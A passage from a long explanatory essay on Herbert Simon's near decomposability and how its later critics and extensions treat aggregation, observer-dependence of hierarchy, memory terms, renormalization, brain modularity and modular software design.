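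Here $a$ is an upper bound on how strongly the fast variables disturb one another through the weak links, $b$ on how strongly the slow variable disturbs the fast ones, and $c$ on how strongly the fast variables affect the slow one. The permitted coupling is higher when the fast variables settle quickly and lower when feedback between the levels is strong.

To test this, Bousquet and Slotine added an air conditioner meant to equalise the temperatures of two rooms on different floors, but with its thermostats swapped, so that it moves heat from the colder room to the warmer one. This reversed flow is half as strong as the normal flow between the other two rooms, so the reduced model predicts that the floors still reach the same temperature. The critical coupling is $\sqrt{2}/7$, or about 0.2.

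At half this coupling, the simulated building behaved as predicted. At two and a half times this coupling, it had several resting states instead of one, and at five times, it was often unstable. The air conditioner then heats the warm room faster than the heat can spread to the rest of the floor. In their equations, the state of equal temperatures already becomes unstable at ε = 0.25, so no guarantee for this building could extend much beyond theirs.

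The bound on the size of the error is much looser. Suppose the floors start one degree apart and all the rooms on a given floor start at the same temperature. At ε = 0.1, the bound allows each room to differ from its floor's mean by up to 1.8 degrees, although the true difference stays below 0.1 degrees. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.09 degrees. When the speeds are only modestly separated, the theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out surprises such as extra resting states than for estimating temperatures.

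Bousquet and Slotine expect the required separations to multiply in a system with several levels. If the critical coupling were 0.2 at each of three levels, the fastest processes would have to be about 125 times as fast as the slowest.

They also qualify Simon's claim that the parts of one group affect other groups only in an aggregate way. In their theorem, each fast variable matters through the value to which it settles, or through its average over time if it keeps fluctuating, and these values can still affect other groups separately. A single number per group is enough only if the pattern of links also makes the parts act on other groups solely through some combined quantity.

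## From 1962 on: is the hierarchy in the world or in the observer?

Every method described so far starts from a list of variables that someone chose. Simon saw in 1962 that this leaves room for doubt about whether the hierarchy is in the world or in the observer. If there are important complex systems without hierarchy, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and powers of calculation. He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not, though he thought his evolutionary argument made the first explanation "at least half the truth".

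Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that complex systems are hierarchic regardless of who observes them. The second is that people notice and explain only the hierarchic ones. The third is that scientists divide systems into levels as a way of working, whether or not the division fits the system.

### Two observers in one building

The watchmaker argument and the 1961 theorem are both reasons to think that the hierarchy is in the world. In the four-cubicle building, the temperature difference between the rooms fades slowly because the dividing wall is thick, and it would do so even if nobody cared about the difference. But the theorem takes the cubicles as given, and an observer who started from other variables might find other groups.

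Suppose a second observer has odd instruments. They show the average of cubicles 1 and 3, the average of cubicles 2 and 4, and half the difference within each of these pairs. With the same starting temperatures as before (30, 18, 10 and 14 degrees) and ε = 0.01, the readings are:

| Reading | At the start | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 and 3 | 20 | 18.0 |
| Average of 2 and 4 | 16 | 18.0 |
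| Half the difference between 1 and 3 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Half the difference between 2 and 4 | 2 | 5.8 |

In these variables, the two averages affect each other at a rate of about 1 per minute, and so do the two half-differences. The links between averages and half-differences have a strength of only 0.005. This observer also finds a nearly decomposable system with two groups, but neither group is a room. Keeping one number per group gives 18.0 and 5.8. Their sum, 23.8, and their difference, 12.2, are the mean temperatures of the two rooms.

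The observers agree about the slow variables even though they disagree about the groups. Rewriting linear equations in new variables without losing information never changes the decay rates, but it can create, rearrange or destroy the blocks in the matrix. The theorem is therefore better evidence that slow variables are in the world than that groups are. We need some further reason to prefer the rooms, for example that we can open a window in one cubicle but not in an average of two.

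But not every summary works. Someone who kept only the two averages would see 18 degrees from the third minute on and think the building's temperatures had stopped changing, although cubicle 1 would still cool by almost six degrees.

Observers choose how long to watch and how much error to accept. In a building with wide spectral gaps, they select one of a few existing levels by making these choices. The earlier row of 100 equally linked cubicles has no such gap, so the levels come from the analyst, who can draw a boundary after every fifth cubicle or every tenth.

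### What people can keep in mind

A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, and the groups affect each other only through their totals, someone studying the system has to consider 4,500 pairs of parts within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, about a fiftieth as many pairs in all.

People also seem to store knowledge in this form. Simon mentions that the psychologist George Miller recorded how people draw a face. They begin with the outline, then add eyes, nose and mouth, and then pupils and lashes if someone asks for more. Simon compares this to a topical outline, which can record where the eye is relative to the nose but not where an eyelash is relative to a nostril. He thinks the loss of such relations explains much of the difference between an untrained person's drawing and a trained artist's.

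A filter like this can badly distort our impression of what is common. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 complex systems are nearly decomposable, and that scientists manage to explain 90 percent of these but only 1 percent of the others. They will have explained 90 nearly decomposable systems and 99 others. Almost half of the systems they understand will be nearly decomposable, compared with 1 percent of all systems. These invented figures show why a list of well-understood examples is weak evidence for Simon's claim that such systems are common.

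However, an observer with limited memory more easily understands anything with a short description, and hierarchy is only one way to make a description short. Simon describes a square of 64 letters with 35 symbols, because the square is built from repeated blocks of four that form larger repeated blocks. But he also mentions the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, which has no blocks and is even easier to describe, since each number is two more than the last. Physicists likewise understand a diamond well because one small pattern repeats throughout, although no weak links divide it. The systems we fail to understand are the irregular ones, and some of those may be hierarchic too.

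### Elsasser's cell

Simon was arguing against the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had claimed in *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958) that microscopic structure averages out in a crystal but not in a living cell. Elsasser thought that, over time, the structural details of protein molecules influence the cell's chemical reactions and, through them, its behaviour "at all levels". He acknowledged that this reasoning was only qualitative.

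Simon answered in a footnote that Elsasser had ignored how much hierarchy simplifies a description. Some details of a cell's microscopic structure control its slow development, and others control its fast metabolism. Simon thought biologists could separate the two kinds of detail, and so need not despair of untangling the causes.

Neither gave measurements. Whether a detail matters later depends on whether its effects shrink or grow. In the building, unevenness inside a room shrinks at a rate of 2 per minute, so a difference of a thousandth of a degree between two cubicles soon disappears. If some feedback made the difference grow at that rate instead, it would reach 0.4 degrees within three minutes.

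Genetics suggests that each man was partly right. In sickle-cell disease, a one-letter change in a haemoglobin gene replaces one amino acid with another. The altered molecules stick together and deform red blood cells, which may cause pain and organ damage. A microscopic detail thus affects every level, as Elsasser expected. But the gene stays the same for a lifetime while the molecules around it collide constantly, so it is also a slow variable, which Simon's reply allows for.

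But Simon gives up more with this reply than he admits. Details that change slowly can be numerous, and they need not be averages. The human genome has about three billion letters, and no single number can summarize them. We can still separate fast processes from slow ones in a cell, but we can no longer assume that each group needs only one summary variable.

The commentary *Simon on complexity* raises a related objection about chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. It calls Simon's passage on observers a "pre-chaos" view. Simon did discuss chaos in the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, but he didn't change his position on near decomposability. The commentary offers the 2011 uprisings in Arab countries as an explicitly speculative example, since an internet outage or the defection of one leader might have tipped a city towards protest or away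 from it. Chaos among the parts makes a summary fail only when small differences grow large enough to change the aggregate. The paths of gas molecules are chaotic, for example, but the temperature of the gas is still easy to predict.

### Dividing things up in order to study them

In *Complexity and Organization*, a response to Simon's paper, Wimsatt (1974) compared different ways of dividing a piece of granite and a fruit fly into parts. He called the granite descriptively simple because dividing it by chemical composition, density or electrical conductivity gives about the same boundaries, which follow the mineral grains. Dividing the fly by organs, types of cell or kinds of chemical reaction gives boundaries that don't match, so he called it descriptively complex.

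He also called a system interactionally complex if strongly linked variables belong to different descriptions. Human blood sugar, for example, depends on hormones, on the liver and muscles, and on what a person decides to eat, so a scientist who uses only one description leaves out strong causes. None of the descriptions is arbitrary, but each makes the system look more separable than it is.

The mismatch between descriptions has limits. *Parts as proxies*, which builds on Simon and Wimsatt, accepts that several functions may use the same part of an organism, but argues that organisms with more types of parts should generally perform more functions, so a biologist could use the number of part types as a rough measure of how many functions an organism performs.

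In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined the practice of dividing systems into parts. Biologists often assume that a system's behaviour comes from a few separate tasks, each done by one part. They assume this before they know whether it is true, because it gives them somewhere to begin. The assumption can mislead, as it did with fermentation. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Biochemists later found that fermentation takes a chain of about a dozen reactions. Some of the later reactions regenerate substances that earlier ones use up, so no single step does the fermenting.

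Buchner's assumption was wrong, but it led to experiments that exposed the mistake. Even when scientists adopt levels for convenience, this is a reason not to conclude that the levels exist only in their minds. If they did, one division would work as well as another.

Paul Cilliers thought Simon was too optimistic about near decomposability. In his own work, he stressed that several hierarchies can cut across one another, and in his introduction to Simon's paper, he suggested that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

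An example makes this apparent paradox precise. Suppose 100 people work in ten firms of ten and live in ten streets of ten, with one employee of each firm in every street. Each person's opinion moves towards that of every colleague at rate 1. If only colleagues influenced each other, the firms would be completely separate, and disagreements within each would fade at rate 10. If neighbours influence each other just as strongly, disagreements between firms also fade at rate 10, as do disagreements between streets, and all other disagreements fade at rate 20. Either kind of influence alone would divide the population into completely separate groups, but when both act, there is no period in which we can study a firm or a street by itself.

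If neighbours had only a hundredth of the influence of colleagues, disagreements between firms would fade at rate 0.1, and the firms would be good groups again. Simon hoped that links cutting across a hierarchy are weak, but whether they are has to be measured in each case.

Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, goes further than Cilliers. She argues that the usual ways of ordering things into levels, such as by composition, size or speed, give different results. An elephant and a speck of waste are both parts of the same ecosystem, so ordering by composition may put them on the same level despite their sizes. A sodium ion can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water, and may change its level by moving from one to the other. She points out that even Simon mixes two orderings. His evolutionary argument concerns levels that arose one after another in the history of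 life. But he also lists tissues and organs, even though many multicellular organisms have no organs, and these levels fit better into an account of how a single organism develops.

Most of these arguments are objections to universal levels on which we could place everything in nature. The theorem requires only groups within one system, and Potochnik agrees that composition is good at showing how parts nest inside wholes.

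Her example about speed is a bigger problem for Simon, who expected larger systems to change more slowly. In an old water system, the solder in a single joint may creep for years before the whole network suddenly fails, so the small process is slower than the large one. Similarly, in the tank and pump that followed van der Pol's equation, a slow change in the water level removed a resting state and the pump jumped. Potochnik concludes that talk of levels may mislead scientists more than it informs them, even when they treat it as a rule of thumb.

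### Do different methods find the same groups?

We could test whether named groups are real by finding groups from interaction data alone and comparing them with the named ones. Hric, Darst and Fortunato did this for many large networks in *Community detection in networks* (2014), using several detection methods. The groups they found often matched the named ones poorly. This counts against the assumption that familiar categories follow the densest links, but it doesn't show that the categories are unreal, because the recorded links may be the wrong ones. A list of online friendships, for instance, omits most of what holds a family together.

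A good match can also mislead. If a researcher asks employees only about contacts with people in their own department, the departments will appear in the data whether or not they matter.

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, proposes a broader test that he calls *robustness*. We should trust that something is real to the extent that we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Even mediocre methods can be convincing together if their errors are independent. For example, if three such methods each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 percent.

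The calculation depends on independence, which is hard to check. For example, agreement between different IQ tests was much weaker evidence of their validity than psychologists once thought, because the designers of newer tests had chosen questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests.

Wimsatt also discusses the mesosome, a structure that biologists saw inside bacteria under the electron microscope and took for a new part of the cell. It appeared after several different methods of preparing the specimens, which seemed to confirm that it was real, but its size and number varied with the method in ways that made no sense for a real cell part. By the mid-1980s biologists had recipes for producing mesosomes and for avoiding them, and strong evidence that the preparation itself made the cell membrane fold inwards. Philosophers still disagreed about how much the rejection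 of the mesosome depended on robustness and how much on theories of what a cell part should be like.

Molecules pass this kind of test easily. Chemists can identify them by their weight, by the light they absorb and by how their crystals scatter X-rays, and these methods fail for different reasons. Simon's departments and villages haven't passed a comparable test. Wimsatt doubts that neat levels are common in society. He thinks much of what psychologists and social scientists study consists of "causal thickets", or contains many of them. In these networks, the connections are so rich that no set of levels captures them. If he is right, different methods should produce different groupings there, and each grouping would depend heavily on the method used.

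### Human scales and human instruments

Simon's doubt has come up again in a recent dispute about artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples. Networks with different designs often come to represent images or texts in similar ways. Some researchers take this as a sign that the networks are discovering the structure of the world. A related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many kinds of mind will use the same summaries.

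Stakenborg (2026), in *An ontology of representations*, accepts that the similarity exists but explains it differently. These networks learn from photographs and texts made by people, who recorded things that interested them and were of a convenient size. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and decided where to point them. She also suspects selective reporting. Researchers readily notice that two networks both detect edges, but may pay less attention to units that respond to an odd mixture, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

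Stakenborg argues that even physics doesn't supply a unique set of summaries. To calculate the entropy of a gas in classical physics, physicists divide the possible positions and speeds of its particles into small cells, and the theory doesn't fix their size. Different observers might therefore arrive at different summaries.

This example is weaker than it looks, because for a given number of particles, choosing smaller cells adds the same constant to the entropy of every state, so the increase when a gas expands stays the same. Most of the more radical ways to divide up the possibilities would give summaries that are useless for prediction, like the two averages that stayed at 18 degrees while the building was still changing.

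A commenter on the essay offers experimental evidence against the idea that shared data explain everything. Scrambling the order of events in the training data destroyed 95 percent of what the commenter's network had picked up, so the network had learned more than how often each item appears. The same approach worked on data about gene activity, where it raised one score from 0.534, little better than guessing, to 0.902. These are the commenter's own results, and nobody has reviewed them. They show that a learning method can carry over from texts to genes, but not that different learners end up with the same concepts.

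Wimsatt's test suggests a better reply. It doesn't matter that people built all the instruments, as long as their errors are independent. A mercury thermometer depends on the expansion of a liquid, an electrical one on the resistance of a metal, and an infrared one on radiation. When all three give the same temperature for a bath, the fact that people built them is a poor explanation for the match.

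This reply doesn't answer Stakenborg's point about scale. Instruments may be accurate about everything they detect and still miss whatever is too small, too fast or too slow for them, and observers who share those instruments will miss the same things. She expects that a network trained only on simulations of quantum physics, or on protein folding, might form concepts that don't translate into ours. A good test would be to train a network only on the positions and speeds of simulated gas molecules and see whether it comes to represent temperature without anyone having named it.

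## From the 1970s on: strongly coupled systems

The simulated gas in that test has no weakly linked groups, because any molecule may collide with any other, yet temperature still summarizes it well. So aggregates can work without the weak links Ando and Simon relied on, and since the 1970s physicists and mathematicians have learned a good deal about when this happens.

### When averages no longer determine their own future

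If the coupling in the four-cubicle building is raised to 1, the dividing wall conducts heat as well as the partitions do. Starting temperatures of 24, 24, 12, 12 and 36, 12, 12, 12 both give room means of 24 and 12 degrees, so a model with one temperature per room makes the same forecast for both. But in the second case no heat crosses the dividing wall at first, because cubicles 2 and 3 are equally warm. After one minute, the room means are 5.8 degrees apart in the first case and 8.0 in the second. At a coupling of 0.01, the gap between the room means would never differ by more than about 0.06 degrees from one case to the other.

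The stronger coupling has narrowed the spectral gap from 201 to 3.4. Unevenness inside a room now lasts long enough to affect the means.

Knowing the past can make up for not knowing the individual cubicles. Take the mirror-image rooms again, with $m$ for the first room's relative mean and $d$ for how far cubicle 1 is above it. Solving the earlier equation for $d$ exactly and substituting the result gives

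$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\varepsilon\, m(t) + \varepsilon^2\!\int_0^t e^{-(2+\varepsilon)s}\, m(t-s)\,ds + \varepsilon\, e^{-(2+\varepsilon)t}\, d(0).$$

The first term depends only on the present mean, and the last depends on the initial unevenness, whose effect fades. The integral, called the *memory term*, adds up all earlier means, with recent ones counting most. Earlier means matter because heat that crossed the wall a moment ago cooled cubicle 2 more than cubicle 1, and a cooler cubicle 2 now loses less heat.

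Once the fast pattern has decayed, the memory term is about half a percent of the first term at ε = 0.01, but 41 percent at ε = 1. At ε = 1, leaving it out gives a slow rate of 1 instead of the true 0.586. Treating $m$ as constant over the short time the memory lasts gives 0.667, the same result as adiabatic elimination.

Sadao Nakajima, Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori developed the general version, now usually called the Mori–Zwanzig formalism. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) explains that an analyst may pick any summary variables and obtain an exact equation for them with the same three parts: one for the present, one for the past and one for the influence of the discarded variables. This equation is usually extremely difficult to solve, but it becomes simple if the influence of the past fades much faster than the chosen variables change. For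 that to happen, the analyst has to include every slow variable, and the formalism doesn't identify which variables are slow.

Conserved quantities are good candidates for the variables to keep. The energy in a region of fluid changes only when energy crosses the region's boundary, which takes a long time if the region is large. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski consider the densities of mass, momentum and energy a reasonable choice for fluids. Keeping only the mass density means assuming that everything else settles in the time the mass density takes to change.

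If the variables kept in the summary leave out too much, their equations must keep a memory term that depends on their past values. In *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman add that forecasting always requires some knowledge of the discarded variables, which they take from statistics about how those variables usually behave.

### A uniform rod

For a case where averages work without weak links, treat a uniform metal rod as the earlier row of 100 cubicles, with each pair of neighbouring cells exchanging heat at rate 1 per minute. Its patterns are waves. From a formula that Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, derives for a path of any length, the pattern with $k$ half-waves along the rod decays at rate

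$$r_k = 2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{100}.$$

The slowest nonzero rates are 0.00099, 0.0039 and 0.0089 per minute, and the rest increase with no large gap. Ten averages can represent at most ten patterns, including the one that never decays. The slowest pattern they leave out decays at 0.098 per minute, only 1.2 times the fastest rate they keep. By this measure, the rod is even further from being nearly decomposable than the building at ε = 1.

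We now divide the rod into ten blocks of ten cells and keep only each block's mean temperature. A block gains or loses heat only at its borders, so we need the temperature difference between the two cells that meet at each border. The simplest assumption is that each block has a single temperature throughout, as in the one-temperature-per-room model. The full difference between neighbouring means then drives the heat flow, and the predicted slowest rate is 0.0098, ten times too fast.

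Assuming that the temperature changes smoothly along the rod gives a better estimate. The middles of neighbouring blocks are ten cells apart, so the two cells at the border differ by only about a tenth of the difference between the blocks' means. The flow is then a tenth as large, and the predicted slowest rate is 0.00098, within 1 percent of the true one.

| Half-waves along the rod | Exact rate | One temperature up to the border | Smooth profile |
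|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00099 | 0.0098 | 0.00098 |
| 2 | 0.0039 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.0089 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| 9 | 0.079 | 0.39 | 0.039 |

The smooth model is accurate for temperature differences that extend over several blocks. For differences between one block and the next, as in the last row, its rate is half the true rate. Using smaller blocks, twenty of five cells each, reduces the error in the slowest rate from 0.8 to 0.2 percent.

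A theorem in Spielman's notes explains why the first model is too fast. For any temperature profile with a mean of zero, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring cells, divided by the sum of the squared temperatures, is never below the slowest nonzero rate. A profile that is flat inside each block changes only in nine large jumps, which make the sum of squared differences large. Spielman instead tries a straight line from one end to the other. For 100 cells this gives 0.0012, only about 20 percent above the slowest nonzero rate.

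The same error occurs when programmers merge cells into blocks to solve large systems of equations. *Lean Algebraic Multigrid (LAMG)* (2011) describes a factor-of-two error for blocks of two cells and fixes it by correcting the blocks' equations. If the blocks differ in size, no single correction factor works for the whole rod, because the distance between the centres of neighbouring blocks varies.

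According to *Optimal Prediction for Hamiltonian partial differential equations*, aggregates can be predicted from their own current values, without a memory term, if their rates of change are approximately combinations of the same aggregates. The flow across a border doesn't meet this condition for every temperature profile, because it depends on two individual cells. But sharp differences inside a block disappear in about ten minutes, after which the profile is smooth enough for the block means to determine the flow.

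Distance slows equalization, as the thick wall did in Simon's building. A stretch ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long to even out. Long-range forces would bypass this delay, and quantum entanglement also limits arguments from local interaction.

The rod example also depends on heat being conserved. If every cell lost heat to the air at a rate of 1 per minute, every temperature pattern would decay at least that fast. By the time the temperature within a block had evened out, less than 0.01% of the block's original warmth would remain, leaving almost nothing to predict.

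The ten blocks would get a high score for modularity, a common measure of how well a network divides into groups, even though their borders are arbitrary. Yu and colleagues found that the best groups in a uniform grid grow gradually as the observation time increases. In less regular networks, a group can remain the best choice over a range of times before a larger one replaces it.

### Matter at a critical point

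In the rod, small irregularities average out long before the large differences disappear. Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, describes materials in which no block size separates small fluctuations from large ones. At 218 atmospheres and a certain temperature, water and steam become indistinguishable. Drops and bubbles of every size mix, from atomic to visible, and those about a thousandth of a millimetre across scatter so much light that the fluid looks milky. Similarly, at the temperature where a magnet loses its magnetisation, its atoms form aligned regions of every size.

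Lev Landau's older theory averaged over atomic-scale fluctuations and treated what remained as smooth. It wrongly predicts the correlation length, the distance over which atoms tend to align. When the temperature comes ten times closer to the critical point from above, this distance should grow by a factor of 3.2 according to Landau's theory, but the measured factor is about 4.6. Wilson instead averaged out the fluctuations one scale at a time, starting with the smallest, and corrected the equations for the larger scales at each step. Even a greatly simplified version of his calculation gives a factor of 4.0.

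Leo Kadanoff had suggested that a block of 2 × 2 × 2 atoms acts like a single larger atom with its own effective temperature and magnetic field. At the critical point, these effective values are the same for blocks of any size. In Wilson's theory, repeated averaging brings the equations to a *fixed point*, where they stop changing and the atomic details no longer matter. This explains why liquids, magnets and alloys approach their critical points in the same way.

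In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) tested how many details matter in a simulated magnet of 64 × 64 sites. The model's 13 parameters were an external field and 12 interactions between nearby sites. They calculated how much each combination of parameters affects the observations, first with every site visible and then with fewer and fewer. Only two combinations, the external field and the distance from the critical temperature, kept their influence.

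Machta and colleagues found a similar reduction in particles that hop at random along a line. Suppose one kind of particle moves up to three cells in either direction or stays put, and each of these seven outcomes has probability 1/7. A second kind never moves exactly two cells, and each of its five possible outcomes has probability 1/5. The two kinds are easy to tell apart after one step. After 100 steps, both follow almost the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 cells. For particles that neither appear nor vanish, only the average drift and the rate of spreading matter in the long run.

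But describing the state of a system with few important parameters may still take many variables. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes *state-space compression*, in which a coarse description of a system's state predicts its future, from *parameter-space compression*, in which its overall behaviour depends on only a few combinations of underlying constants. Simon's room temperatures are an example of state-space compression. At a magnet's critical point, someone who knows the temperature and the external field can calculate how common large aligned regions are, but they would also have to measure the magnet's state to know where one is now.

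### Turbulence

Large currents in the atmosphere break up into eddies thousands of miles wide, which break up into smaller and smaller ones, down to about a millimetre, where the air's viscosity damps them. Wilson estimated that simulating all these eddies would need about $10^{25}$ grid points. The *Press release* for his 1982 Nobel Prize listed turbulence among the unsolved problems to which his method might apply.

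The local densities of mass, momentum and energy are still enough to describe turbulent air. Its smallest eddies are about a millimetre across, and nothing important happens between that scale and the scale of atoms, so molecular motion averages out.

There is no such gap above a millimetre. When a forecaster divides the atmosphere into kilometre-wide blocks, each gains or loses mass, momentum and energy only through its faces, just as the rod's blocks exchange heat only at their borders. But here the averages do not determine the flow. Suppose air crosses half of a face at 10 metres per second and is still at the other half. The mean speed is 5 metres per second, but the air carries twice as much momentum across as a uniform wind of that speed would, because momentum flow grows with the square of the speed. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the effect of eddies that the averages leave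 out.

Past values of the averages, which enter a reduced model through a memory term, can help with this. *Renormalization and blow-up for the 3D Euler equations* (2018), which concerns frictionless fluids, warns that a reduced model may go wrong if it drops this term without a good reason. In *Renormalized Reduced Order Models with Memory for Long Time Prediction* (2017), simulations were accurate only with the memory term, even where it was very small.

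The choice of which variables to leave out also matters. *Stochastic Optimal Prediction for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky Equation* examines a simpler equation that also has chaotic solutions. Some of its waves are unstable, meaning that small ones grow. When the reduced model kept all the unstable waves, its forecasts were good for a relatively long time and it needed only a short memory, but leaving out just one of them made the memory long.

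The unstable wave supports the objection about chaos in *Simon on complexity*, which counts turbulence among its best examples. Modelers cannot leave the wave out of a reduced model on the grounds that it soon fades, but they could address the problem by adding it to the summary.

### Brain networks

Researchers disagree about how far brains divide into modules. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (2010) searched wiring maps for modules, and then for smaller modules inside them. The nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* had four significant levels, as did a computer chip. A human brain had three levels in a map based on diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres, but only two in a map based on conventional MRI. The count therefore depends partly on the method.

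Such a hierarchy may come mainly from short connections. *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity* (2014) compares the human cortex with artificial networks. A hierarchical pattern appeared in those with similar spatial constraints, but not in random ones. One explanation is that most connections in the cortex are local and its best-connected regions lie near the centre.

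These well-connected regions, or hubs, link the modules to one another, as the metal duct linked the rooms in the earlier building example. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) compares the wiring of *C. elegans*, cats, macaques and humans with altered versions without either the modules or the hubs. Removing either made the simulated activity less complex. Hubs therefore seem to be as much a part of brain organisation as modules, and an analyst can't leave them out just to get separate groups.

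Wiring maps also don't show how the brain uses its connections. *Influence of goals on modular brain network organization during working memory* (2023) reports that brain activity was less modular when people saw something relevant to their task. People with less modular activity in these trials also had better working memory. This suggests that a division into groups may suit one task better than another, though it doesn't prove that less modular activity improved their memory.

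*Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* (2024) cites growing evidence that information about what an animal perceives and does is spread over many brain areas. Some of it may be *synergistic*, meaning that the areas together carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose two areas are each active half the time, independently of each other, and a tone plays exactly when both are active or both are quiet. A recording from either area alone gives no information about the tone, but recordings from both show exactly when it plays. One number per area would still be an adequate summary here, but studying each area separately would miss the signal.

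*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) concludes that nobody has conclusively established how the brain's structural modules relate to specialised functions. *Tripartite organization of brain state dynamics underlying spoken narrative comprehension* (2025), a study of people listening to stories, proposes that regions do specialise but that their importance changes during a task. If so, a fixed grouping of regions could correctly describe what each region does and still poorly predict how the regions will interact a moment later.

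To apply the 1961 theorem, researchers would also have to show that each module settles before the others affect it, and counting connections cannot show this. Brains could still have good aggregates if their modules failed this test. Near decomposability with fast settling inside every group is enough for good aggregates, but the rod shows that it is not necessary. But the explanation for the rod doesn't carry over directly to brains, because nerve cells start and stop firing, while the heat in the rod only moves from place to place.

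## 1972 to 2026: modularity in design, evolution and neural networks

Engineers, biologists and neuroscientists call a system *modular* if it divides into fairly separate parts, but they mean different things by "separate". The parts may interact weakly, as the 1961 theorem requires. They may have few connections between them, which a wiring map of a brain can show. Or they may have separate functions. A metal duct between two rooms is a single connection but a strong interaction, while a thousand hairline cracks in the wall are many connections that carry almost no heat. You can't tell from the duct or the cracks whether one room is a kitchen and the other a bedroom.

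Much of this work goes back to Simon's 1962 paper. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), a debate over whether to design products as modules or as integrated wholes revived interest in his early ideas. Some writers simplified those ideas. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* equates modularity with full decomposability, meaning almost no dependence between modules, whereas Simon cared about what the remaining weak links do in the long run.

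### Hiding decisions inside modules

By 1972 programmers knew that they should divide large programs into modules, but they had little advice on where to divide them. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program. The program reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. For example, the line "weak links matter" also appears as "links matter weak" and "matter weak links".

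The first version has one module for each step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) and a master module that runs the steps in order. All of them work on the same tables in memory. In the second version, each module hides one design decision from the others. Only the line storage module contains the details of how the computer stores the text. Any other module that needs a character has to get it by calling the line storage module with a line, word and position. Parnas called this *information hiding*. He then listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change.

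| Decision to change | Modules to rewrite, first version | Modules to rewrite, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory | all | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | all | 1 |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of full copies | 3 | 1 |
| Alphabetizing everything in advance | at least 2 | 1 |

The second version is clearly better for anyone who expects to revise the program, but its modules interact far more while it runs. For example, 1,000 lines of ten words each would produce 10,000 shifts, and sorting them would take more than 100,000 comparisons. Each comparison needs at least two characters. The alphabetizer requests each character from the shifting module, which requests it from line storage, so the sort takes roughly half a million calls between modules. In the first version, the alphabetizer reads the characters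 straight from memory, and the master module only has to start each step once.

The first version is more modular if we look for weak interaction in the running program, but the second is more modular if we look for separate responsibilities. A designer who grouped the routines that call one another most often would merge line storage, shifting and alphabetizing, and would lose most of what Parnas gained. Measurements of how often parts interact, which Courtois had hoped to use in designing operating systems, would be a poor guide to where to draw module boundaries here.

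The disagreement comes from looking at either the program's execution, which takes seconds, or its revision, which takes years. Parnas's modules are strongly linked during execution but weakly linked during revision, when a change to one seldom forces programmers to change another. He proposed a tool that would insert the called routines directly into the finished code to save time, so the boundaries might exist only in the text that programmers edit.

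Parnas cited Dijkstra's levels but not Simon, and he distinguished hierarchy from a clean division into parts more carefully than Simon did. He called a program hierarchical if its modules could be ordered so that the lower ones never depend on the higher ones. He pointed out that a program could have such an order and still expose all its important decisions, or hide them well without having any levels.

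### What a replaceable part is worth

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark estimated the economic value of this freedom to change things. They treated each module as an *option* in the financial sense, because designers may replace it if they find a better one but don't have to.

Suppose that redesigning a whole computer changes its value by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 10 points. The designers keep the old computer if the new one is worse. Their average gain is then

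$$E[\max(0, X)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma,$$

or about 4 points. Now divide the same computer into 25 independent modules, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that the total variation is unchanged. Redesigning one module gains 0.8 points on average, and redesigning all of them gains 20. The gain is five times as large because the designers can keep the good modules and discard the bad ones, whereas before they had to accept or reject everything together. With $J$ equal modules the gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{J}$.

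Experiments cost money. If redesigning each module costs half a point, a new design for the whole computer costs 12.5 points, which is too much for an average gain of 4. The modular computer still gains about 7.5 points after costs. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) add up these net values over all modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture. A positive result justifies the investment. The value of each module depends on how much the results of redesigning it vary, on the cost of experiments, and on the module's "visibility", meaning how much other modules rely on its details, which is low for the decisions Parnas hides. Replacing a highly visible module means changing the modules that rely on it too.

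The calculation assumes that the modules are independent. If a better disk drive makes the processor less reliable, adding up the separate gains overstates the total, and designers may have to test combinations of modules. So the option value depends on how nearly decomposable the design is.

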